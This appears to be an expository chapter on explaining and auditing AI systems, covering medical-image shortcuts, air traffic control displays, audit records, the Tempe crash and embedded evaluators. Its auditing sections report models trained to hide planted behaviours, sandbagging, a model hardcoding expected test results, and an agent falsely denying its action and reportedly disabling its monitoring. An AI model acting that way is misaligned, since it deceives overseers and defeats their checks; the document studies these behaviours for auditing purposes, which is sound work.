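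Knowing what to look for helps an inspector choose which images to examine. A heatmap can mark a tag only if the image contains it. If one image in 100 has the tag, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues advise inspectors to use images that contain the suspected cue and to request the heatmap for the class associated with it, but this does not help an inspector who has no cue in mind. The markers on the COVID-19 X-rays were much easier to find. They were so regular that they remained visible when the researchers averaged the images, and an earlier study had already found a pneumonia model using text on X-rays.

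*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc methods may detect false cues that nobody suspects. The pneumonia study suggests using a readable model instead, which shows the inspector every term, suspected or not. The skin study suggests using generated images, which can reveal any difference an expert can see.

Inspectors can also examine the training data before a model is trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one possible shortcut. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It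 can find the kind of faint cue that heatmaps miss, but only if someone has thought to build a detector for it.

### Faults planted in language models

A language model has too many parts to inspect one by one, and a fault may appear only in certain conversations. To test auditors, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. In an early test of this kind, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it.

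In *AuditBench*, which reports that result, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They made 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the versions not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about what had been planted, succeeding if any guess was right.

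| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper that begins many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

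The three helpers need no access to the inside of the model, and they beat every tool that does. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on versions trained more strongly against revealing their faults. The honesty tool did badly partly because it made models report faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads.

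Internal tools helped a lot with some faults. One version argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in 14 when it could also use an activation oracle, which describes a model's internal activity in words. But two of the helpers did slightly better, with 15.

The agent did not always reach the right answer when it had good evidence. One version of the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that examined the model's internals pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. But the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

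Questioning a model works best when the model explains its decisions truthfully. *Pando* (2026) tested this by training models to follow simple decision rules and controlling whether they explained those rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning matched or outperformed every method that examined the model's internals, with the same number of queries.

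Models that do not reveal their faults are a harder test for auditors. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors received five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the faulty models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. The AI Security Institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, nevertheless rates methods that examine a model's internals as more promising than questioning it from outside.

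*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also favours internal access. Its method often found substantial bias in models that had seemed nearly unbiased when auditors compared only inputs and outputs. The researchers then confirmed the bias by altering the inputs in a different way, so a better outside test could have found it too. Here the internal method was useful because it showed that the first test had missed the bias.

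These tools are still changing quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends the method that translates a model's internal activity into text. Its text now contains fewer false claims, and it is better at tasks such as detecting that a hint has misled a model. The paper also reports that prolonged training can make the method worse at some of these tasks. Developers therefore need to test such a tool on the faults they want it to find, rather than assume that more training will improve it.

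*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Tests on planted faults could overstate or understate how well a method finds natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually, while Taylor and colleagues note that a deliberately hidden fault may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

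Even if these rates are accurate, a clean audit gives only limited reassurance. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, 80 sound ones and about eight faulty ones would pass, so nearly one in ten approved models would be faulty. On the hardest versions in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22%. At that rate, about one in six approved models would be faulty.

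## Explanations in live safety-critical work

Inspectors miss some faults, and even a reliable system can be used in a situation that nobody tested. An explanation can still prevent an accident if it helps the operator notice in time that the system is wrong. When the system is right, the explanation can show the operator a reason they had missed.

Air traffic controllers have little time to catch an AI's mistake or their own. They keep aircraft apart by a minimum distance, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If two flight paths would bring aircraft closer than that, controllers call it a conflict and tell a pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Suppose an AI recommends turning an airliner left, where another aircraft is climbing into its path. If the display shows that the AI did not account for the climbing aircraft, the controller can refuse. If the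 climbing aircraft is instead on the right and the controller is about to turn the airliner towards it, a brief reason for turning left could prevent the mistake.

### Notice, understand, predict, act

To benefit from an explanation, the controller has to notice what the AI recommends, understand why, predict what would follow and then act. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who study how soldiers work with robots, proposed three levels of transparency to support the first three steps. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) defines level 1 as what the system is doing, including its goals and plans. Level 2 is why it is doing it, including the constraints it has considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen next, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

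For the airliner, "turn left 15 degrees" is level 1, "aircraft climbing on the right" is level 2, and "the two will pass 7 miles apart" is level 3. The table shows how much time a controller would have left after each step. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Information that helps | Time taken | Left from 60 seconds | Left from 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Level 1 | 5 s | 55 s | 9 min 55 s |
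| Understand | Level 2 | 15 s | 40 s | 9 min 40 s |
| Predict | Level 3 | 10 s | 30 s | 9 min 30 s |
| Act (give the instruction, hear the pilot repeat it, wait for the turn) | | 25 s | 5 s | 9 min 5 s |

With a 60-second warning, an explanation that took ten seconds to read would make the controller five seconds late, unless it shortened another step. With ten minutes, the delay would hardly matter. Both warning times are realistic. The simulator in Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* turned converging aircraft amber 60 seconds before they would come too close, then turned them red and sounded an alarm at 30 seconds. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds. The AI tested with Spanish controllers in Valle, Lema and colleagues' *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of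 automation in the ATM domain* looked for conflicts ten minutes ahead.

The 2018 paper on transparency levels describes an experiment in which people watched for threats in a simulated patrol while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. When the display added the robot's predictions to its plans and reasons, people understood its reasons better and predicted its actions more accurately. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not rise. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. However, the paper cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which more transparency helped people classify targets correctly but increased their workload and slowed their decisions, a delay that could make even a better decision useless in air traffic control.

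Drivers have even less time. In a 2015 simulator study by Koo, Kwac and colleagues, the car braked by itself and announced the braking just beforehand. People drove poorly when the message only described the action ("The car is braking"). They drove better when it gave the reason instead ("Obstacle ahead"), and they preferred this message. They drove most safely when it gave both, but the two together made them feel worse.

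### The MAHALO experiments

MAHALO, a European research project, tested whether controllers respond better to recommendations that resemble their own solutions or to recommendations that come with more explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, 32 of whom provided usable data. (Later summaries of the project give 35 or 36 participants.) Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received recommendations for two of these conflicts in three styles:

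- personal recommendations, based on the controller's own earlier solutions
- group recommendations, based on the solutions of all the controllers
- optimised recommendations, which an algorithm calculated without using the controllers' solutions.

The display also came in three versions. The first showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also included text explaining the solution and how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations for both conflicts.

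The style of the recommendation changed how controllers responded, while the display version had no significant effect on average. The table shows which style controllers agreed with most and, where the paper gives figures, how far their final solutions departed from the recommended passing distance, in nautical miles.

| | Higher agreement | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
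| Italy, conflict B | Depended on the display | – | – | – |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | – | – | – |

Personal recommendations did well in Sweden but did worse than optimised ones in the first Italian conflict, perhaps partly because the personal models were weak. Each was based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised recommendations also had different target passing distances, 6.6 or 7.7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, where most controllers had chosen smaller distances themselves.

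The display did make a difference in combination with other factors. In the second Italian conflict, a more detailed display raised agreement with group recommendations but lowered it for personal and optimised ones (p = 0.011). Westin and colleagues also split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual passing distance was to the one in the optimised recommendation. With the most detailed display in the same conflict, the closer half typically kept the recommended distance (a median change of zero), while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

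More detail may therefore have made it easier for controllers to see whether a recommendation suited them. Some would then accept it more readily and others less, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. That would favour transparency, since an explanation should help people reject recommendations they have reason to reject. But the evidence is weak. The groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers divided them after noticing a pattern in the data. Comparing the two groups on seven measures, in four conflicts and with three displays, gives 84 possible tests. Eleven were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

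The experiment also did not vary whether the recommendations were right, so it cannot show whether any display helps controllers catch a mistake, which matters for the project's practical advice. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that personalised recommendations with little transparency bring the greatest benefits, because controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is working correctly. But controllers most need an explanation when it makes a mistake. A personalised system is also less useful as a second opinion. If a controller tends to overlook climbing aircraft, a system trained to imitate that controller may well overlook them too.

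### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MUFASA, an earlier European project, gave 16 controllers recommendations based on their own past solutions. The controllers believed that the recommendations came from automation, and rejected 25% of them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up study to test whether controllers were prejudiced against machines. They told five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, which left too few rejections to show whether the label affected acceptance. Some said afterwards that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. On average, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

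Controllers may also have rejected their own solutions from the previous month because their preferences were inconsistent. When 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times, the researchers defined consistency in four ways, such as always turning the same aircraft or always passing behind the other one. Four of the 14 were not fully consistent by any of these definitions.

### When controllers want explanations

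Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine that an AI had recommended a solution to a conflict in busy traffic. They then asked whether the controllers would want an explanation in 11 situations, including these:

| Situation | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
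| The AI treats two similar conflicts differently | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the AI | 1 of 8, on demand |

The controllers most often wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. In their ranking of the 11 purposes, ensuring safety had a median rank of 1.5, while reports and communication with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. Some controllers hoped that the AI would save them paperwork or help them defend their decisions. Several thought that reading an explanation during live work would take too long. Five saw no use for explanations when they doubted the system, and one of the five said that someone who distrusts an AI will distrust its explanations too.

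The answers came from eight people imagining a system they had never used, so they show what controllers expect more reliably than what would help them. An explanation can be useful even when a controller agrees with the AI, though it is easy to see why controllers would not want one then. If the two agree because both have overlooked the same climbing aircraft, a controller who reads explanations only after a disagreement will not see the one that could reveal the error.

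Controllers who did want explanations during live work described fairly modest ones. One suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen, and another wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Both ideas would help to limit the effort of checking a recommendation.

### Workload and distraction

The Spanish controllers in Valle and colleagues' trials wanted even less. They asked mainly for the aircraft involved, the time left, the expected passing distance, the best solution and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They seemed to value seeing the effect of a solution more than reading the reasons for it. Of the three levels, they wanted 1 and 3 and had little use for 2. They were experts at reading traffic, so they could often see the reasons for themselves. Transparency may have helped people in the military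 experiments more than it helped controllers because the patrol robot's plans were not visible on a radar screen.

The position of an explanation matters too. Valle and colleagues first put the information on a second screen and later moved it onto the radar display. The controllers found this very useful because they did not have to look away from the traffic. But anything added to the radar display can cover other information. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain display of an AI's solution with one that added a heat map of safe and dangerous routes. The participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students nearing the end of training. Brain recordings suggested that the heat map reduced mental workload. In interviews, however, the experts favoured the plain display and warned that the heat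 map could clutter the screen and fix a controller's attention on one conflict while others developed.

Two accounts of this experiment's questionnaire results are hard to reconcile. Cartocci and colleagues report that the heat map made people more willing to use the tool. In an earlier account, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues report that the heat map averaged 2.23 out of 5 for "I would like to use this tool in the future", and the plain display 3.22. Almost all the scores in their table are multiples of one ninth, so the table may cover only nine of the 21 participants.

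The fall in workload also does not show that a heat map would help in live traffic. Participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then had up to a minute to study the solution, without controlling any aircraft at the same time. They could not move on for the first 30 seconds. A picture may be easy to understand under those conditions but still take too much attention from a controller with 15 other aircraft to watch.

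In Westin, Borst and Hilburn's follow-up, nine trainees said a richer diagram made the reasons for a recommendation much easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of recommendations with either diagram. When a recommendation differed from their own solution, their median response time was 13.3 seconds with the richer diagram and 10.2 with the simpler one. The difference was not statistically significant, but a three-second delay would use more than half of the five seconds left in the 60-second example.

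*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on both MAHALO and the heat map experiment, recommends transparency for tasks that are not urgent, such as planning. This is reasonable advice for long explanations, but it should not exclude a short prediction, such as the expected passing distance, which a controller can read at a glance.

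### What the European regulator requires

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how it produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. Even a correct explanation doesn't meet this definition if it arrives after the controller has to act.

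EASA distinguishes operational explainability, for pilots and controllers, from development explainability, for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. It also sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems, which include most of those in this section, assist a person who makes the decision and carries it out. Level 2 systems can act by themselves under a person's full oversight, and level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement.

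These distinctions come from non-binding guidance that EASA published in March 2024. Under this guidance, EASA will not for now accept systems that learn from labelled examples for functions in the two most critical categories of aircraft or air traffic software, and systems that learn without labels face a stricter limit. EASA says this is because the methods for proving such systems safe are not yet mature. Giving the controller a better explanation would not exempt a supplier's system from these limits.

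EASA is preparing binding rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), it planned a second proposal for 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft new guidance covering more types of AI and level 3 systems, with comments due by 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and the new guidance as proposals. It told the authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested they ask whether the role expected of that person is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

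### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show how much can depend on that question. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, together killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI. It acted by itself instead of making recommendations to the pilots.

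Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could feel the nose drop, but nothing in the cockpit identified the cause, and the faulty sensor was also setting off other warnings that divided their attention. A US congressional investigation later reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

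This is strong evidence that operators need to know what their automation can do before something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that an explanation would have saved either aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian flight. That crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the surface back by hand.

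The pilots of the first aircraft lacked a plain description of the system, which a page in the manual could have provided. The accidents therefore provide little evidence about heat maps or lists of reasons. Boeing eventually improved training, but it also made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. These changes to MCAS made the dangerous behaviour much less likely, so fewer crews would have to diagnose it in seconds.

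### No evidence yet on accident rates

There is no good field evidence that explanations of AI recommendations have lowered the rate of accidents or near misses. The air traffic studies described here all took place in simulators or interviews, and a fall in either rate would be hard to detect. If each control centre had ten near misses a year and explanations prevented one in five, researchers would need about 35 centres with explanations and 35 without, for a whole year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accidents are far rarer, so a trial that counted only accidents would have to be much larger.

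Simulators can show whether people understand a display, how quickly they respond and whether they notice a planted failure. Valle and colleagues made their system malfunction in some runs while it was acting by itself, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. But the study had no comparison group without the extra information, and Valle and colleagues attributed the result to the controllers' training. The controllers worried that people who only monitor a system for years would lose the skill to take over.

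A more useful experiment would give controllers mostly correct recommendations and a few dangerous ones, and measure how many seconds before a loss of separation they caught each error with level 1, 2 or 3 information. It should also count how often they rejected safe recommendations. Even then, participants in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas a controller who has seen two years of good recommendations may no longer read the explanation when a dangerous recommendation appears.

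## Records, audits and accident investigations

Investigators often examine a recommendation weeks after the event, when the patient's data, the model and people's memories may have changed. Suppose that in February a doctor followed the hospital alert and moved the patient who had the seizure to intensive care, and that another patient who needed the bed died on the ward. In June the hospital asks an auditor whether the alert was at fault. The file contains the explanation "fast pulse, low blood pressure, high lactate", but the auditor cannot tell whether those readings led the model to issue the alert. The auditor needs a much fuller record to regenerate the explanation and test it.

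### What the record has to contain

| What to store | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Lactate high at 02:25, before the laboratory corrected the result | The auditor runs the model on the corrected reading and gets a different risk |
| Model version | The February model and its threshold of 0.40 | The model updated in March gives the same patient a different risk |
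| Explanation method and its settings | SHAP, with normal readings as the baseline | With a fast pulse as the baseline, pulse gets no credit |
| Output | Risk of 0.60, alert | The auditor has nothing to compare a new run with |
| Full explanation | Scores for every input | The hour of the blood test may have come fourth, just off the screen |
| What the doctor saw | Three reasons, in order | The auditor may test reasons that the doctor never read |
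| What the doctor did | Accepted the recommendation | Nobody can measure overreliance or underreliance |
| Times | Alert at 02:30, opened at 02:41, decision at 02:42 | The doctor may have decided before reading the reasons |

The hospital also needs records of patients who did not trigger an alert. Otherwise the auditor cannot investigate cases where a patient collapsed without an alert, or count how many the model missed.

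A language model requires a longer record, which should include every document the model read, the random choices it made while writing, its full reasoning and its answer. The reasoning is needed because the influence of a hint often shows only there. Even with this record, a second run may come out slightly differently, because rounding errors on the chips can depend on how many requests the chips are handling at once. Suppliers can prevent this, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

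A hospital can test its records before the alert goes live. It could give ten of them to an engineer who did not build the system and ask the engineer to reproduce the recorded risks and reasons. This will reveal a missing setting within an afternoon, while someone can still supply it. Months later, nobody may be able to recover it.

### Preventing later changes

After a death, staff or suppliers may be tempted to tidy up the record. A hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, makes this easy to detect. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string. The hospital can link its records by including the previous string in each new calculation:

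hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the string for record i. If the hospital sends the latest string to an outside body every night, anyone who later changes February's lactate reading must also change every string since then, and the new strings will not match the ones the outside body holds.

The chain protects a record only after someone makes it. It does not correct a false reading or reveal an alert that nobody recorded. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the number of records with, for example, the number of blood tests the laboratory processed.

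### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A supplier that refuses to hand over its model can cheat more easily, for example by using one model to make decisions and a more innocuous one to explain them. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan application. The bank has an interest in giving reasons the applicant cannot contest, because the real ones might be evidence of discrimination. Even with a single model, it could adjust the settings of LIME, which explains a decision by building a small model around that case, until the reasons look harmless.

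ExpProof is designed to prevent both tricks. It works in four steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It also fixes the settings of LIME.
2. The applicant sends their data and a random number. The bank combines this number with one it has already committed to, so neither side can control which altered copies of the case LIME uses.
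3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The explanation is easier to check than to find, because LIME has to search for the small model that fits best, while the proof only has to show that the bank's answer is very close to the best possible one.

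In tests on three sets of financial data, the bank's side took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant's side took about 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant that first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes. It helps applicants far from the borderline, because LIME can't show what would change a decision if all its altered copies get the same one. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs, so these times are a poor guide to how long the proofs would take for a model that reads scans.

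The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's small model is a good approximation. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could pass with a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. Preventing this would require the bank to also prove how it trained the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a particular response. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as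 running the model normally.

A hospital could ask for proofs of only 1% of responses, chosen at random after it receives the answers. This would add between 70% and 95% to the GPU cost, and a supplier who often substituted a cheaper model would soon fail to produce a proof. The proofs would also cover written reasons, but would show only that the model wrote them. Someone would still need to test whether they were its real reasons.

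Proof software can also be faulty. *Unfaithful claims*, by the security firm OtterSec, describes six proof systems that accepted false statements, including a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. ExpProof uses none of the six, but an auditor who relies on a proof also relies on the program that checks it.

### Carrying out an audit

An auditor who can run the model has no need of these proofs. An audit of the hospital alert would have five steps:

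1. **Sample.** The auditor, not the supplier, draws cases at random from the full record, including patients with no alert.
2. **Regenerate.** The auditor runs the stored model on the stored inputs. If the risk differs, the record has the wrong inputs or the wrong model version. If the risk matches but the reasons differ, the fault lies in the explanation method or its settings.
3. **Test.** The auditor applies the removal test and others like it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
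4. **Compare with outcomes.** The auditor looks up what the doctors did and what happened to the patients.
5. **Report.** The auditor publishes the number of cases, the failures and the limits of the work.

Suppose that 1% of the explanations are false. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

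or 299 cases. If 5% were false, 59 cases would be enough, but if only 0.1% were false, the auditor would need 2,995. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false explanation. If the tests catch only 80% of them, the 299 cases become 373.

If one explanation in a sample of 299 is false, the true rate of false explanations could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. A sample of that size is large enough to raise concern but too small to measure the rate accurately.

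Random sampling across the whole hospital also works badly when errors are concentrated in one place. Suppose that one alert in 20 comes from the maternity ward, where 10% of the explanations are false, and that all the explanations elsewhere are true. A random sample of 299 cases from the whole hospital would have only a 78% chance of including a false explanation, whereas a random sample of 29 cases from the maternity ward would have a 95% chance. The auditor should therefore sample the whole hospital and also take a separate sample from each group of patients for whom the model is likely to fail.

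Comparing recommendations with outcomes takes medical judgement. If a patient is moved to intensive care after an alert and does not deteriorate, the alert may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. The same ambiguity made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data.

Missing records can make the results look better than they are. If the auditor cannot regenerate nine of the 299 cases and finds nothing wrong with the other 290, the report should not say only that no explanation was false. Those nine are 3% of the sample, and records may be most likely to go missing when something has gone wrong.

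### What auditors cannot learn without the model

An auditor who has only the records can compare recommendations with outcomes, as researchers did with the Epic Sepsis Model. The auditor can also check whether a sepsis alert misses more patients on one ward than on another, but cannot find out what the model would have recommended if a patient's lactate had been normal, because nobody ran the model on that case. If the model relies on the hour of the blood test and the explanations never mention it, the auditor may have no reason to suspect this.

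An auditor could look for contradictions between stored explanations, such as quite different reasons given for two nearly identical patients. Yadav and colleagues point out that this requires many recommendations with their explanations, which an individual loan applicant does not have. A hospital has thousands, but a supplier whose explanations are consistently false would still pass this check.

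An auditor who can send new cases to the model can solve much of this by removing inputs and planting hints. These tests do not show whether the supplier is answering with the same model that runs on the ward, but a commitment can settle that. The auditor also needs the training data and the model's internal activity to learn why the model has a fault and whether it has others that the test cases do not trigger.

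### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash because the car had recorded how it classified the objects it detected, and a camera had filmed the operator.

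| Seconds before impact | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system changes its classification several times |
| 1.2 | The system identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

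The log showed that the car, travelling at 45 mph, had detected the pedestrian from more than 110 metres away. This ruled out the explanation that its sensors missed her in the dark, which someone who knew only that the car had failed to brake might have guessed. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, describes how the system restarted its tracking each time it changed its classification of her. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the car was too close to brake safely by the time the system recognised the danger. That was 1.2 seconds before impact, or about 24 metres away at 45 mph.

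The log did not record every cause of the accident. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so, but the video shows her looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed two failings at Uber that sensors do not record: poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of operators.

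After the crash, Uber changed its software, operating practices and organisation. Among other changes, it made the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking available while its own system was driving. Uber had previously switched both off without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this change reduced the risk, and made recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of motor vehicle authorities.

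Records existed before the accident, but no outside authority had used them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. Most of the incidents were minor, but in one an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision, and regular auditors might have investigated why.

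The design of Uber's system also helped the inquiry. The system gave objects readable labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle" before selecting an action, so the log contained a kind of explanation. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would have no such labels to record. Investigators would need a copy of the network to rerun it on altered images and see which changes affected the steering or braking.

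### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a device that would record the robot's sensor readings, movements and internal states. The record would include the states of the "ethical governor", a component that weighs the ethical consequences of the robot's actions, so that investigators could discover exactly why it had made a wrong decision. That is realistic when the governor follows readable rules, but if it is a neural network, interpreting the recorded states would itself require research.

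Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. It covers sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions, and is meant for near misses as well as accidents. A common format would help investigators compare incidents involving robots from different manufacturers.

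The same group has also staged accidents to practise investigating them. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their testimony with the black box data to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. Role play cannot show how well the method would work when witnesses fear losing their jobs, but it can reveal before a real accident which data an investigator would lack.

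AI agents carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI has described a case in which an agent falsely denied its own action, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's own account therefore cannot serve as the record, and separate software that the agent cannot change has to keep the log.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

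Few hospitals could audit a large language model themselves, so they depend on evaluators to whom the developer gives access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators are to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions with the public.

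NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted information. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

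OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the team's questions is whether anyone could detect from a model's reasoning that it was trying to subvert its developers' controls. This is a much harder version of the question of whether a model's written reasons are true.

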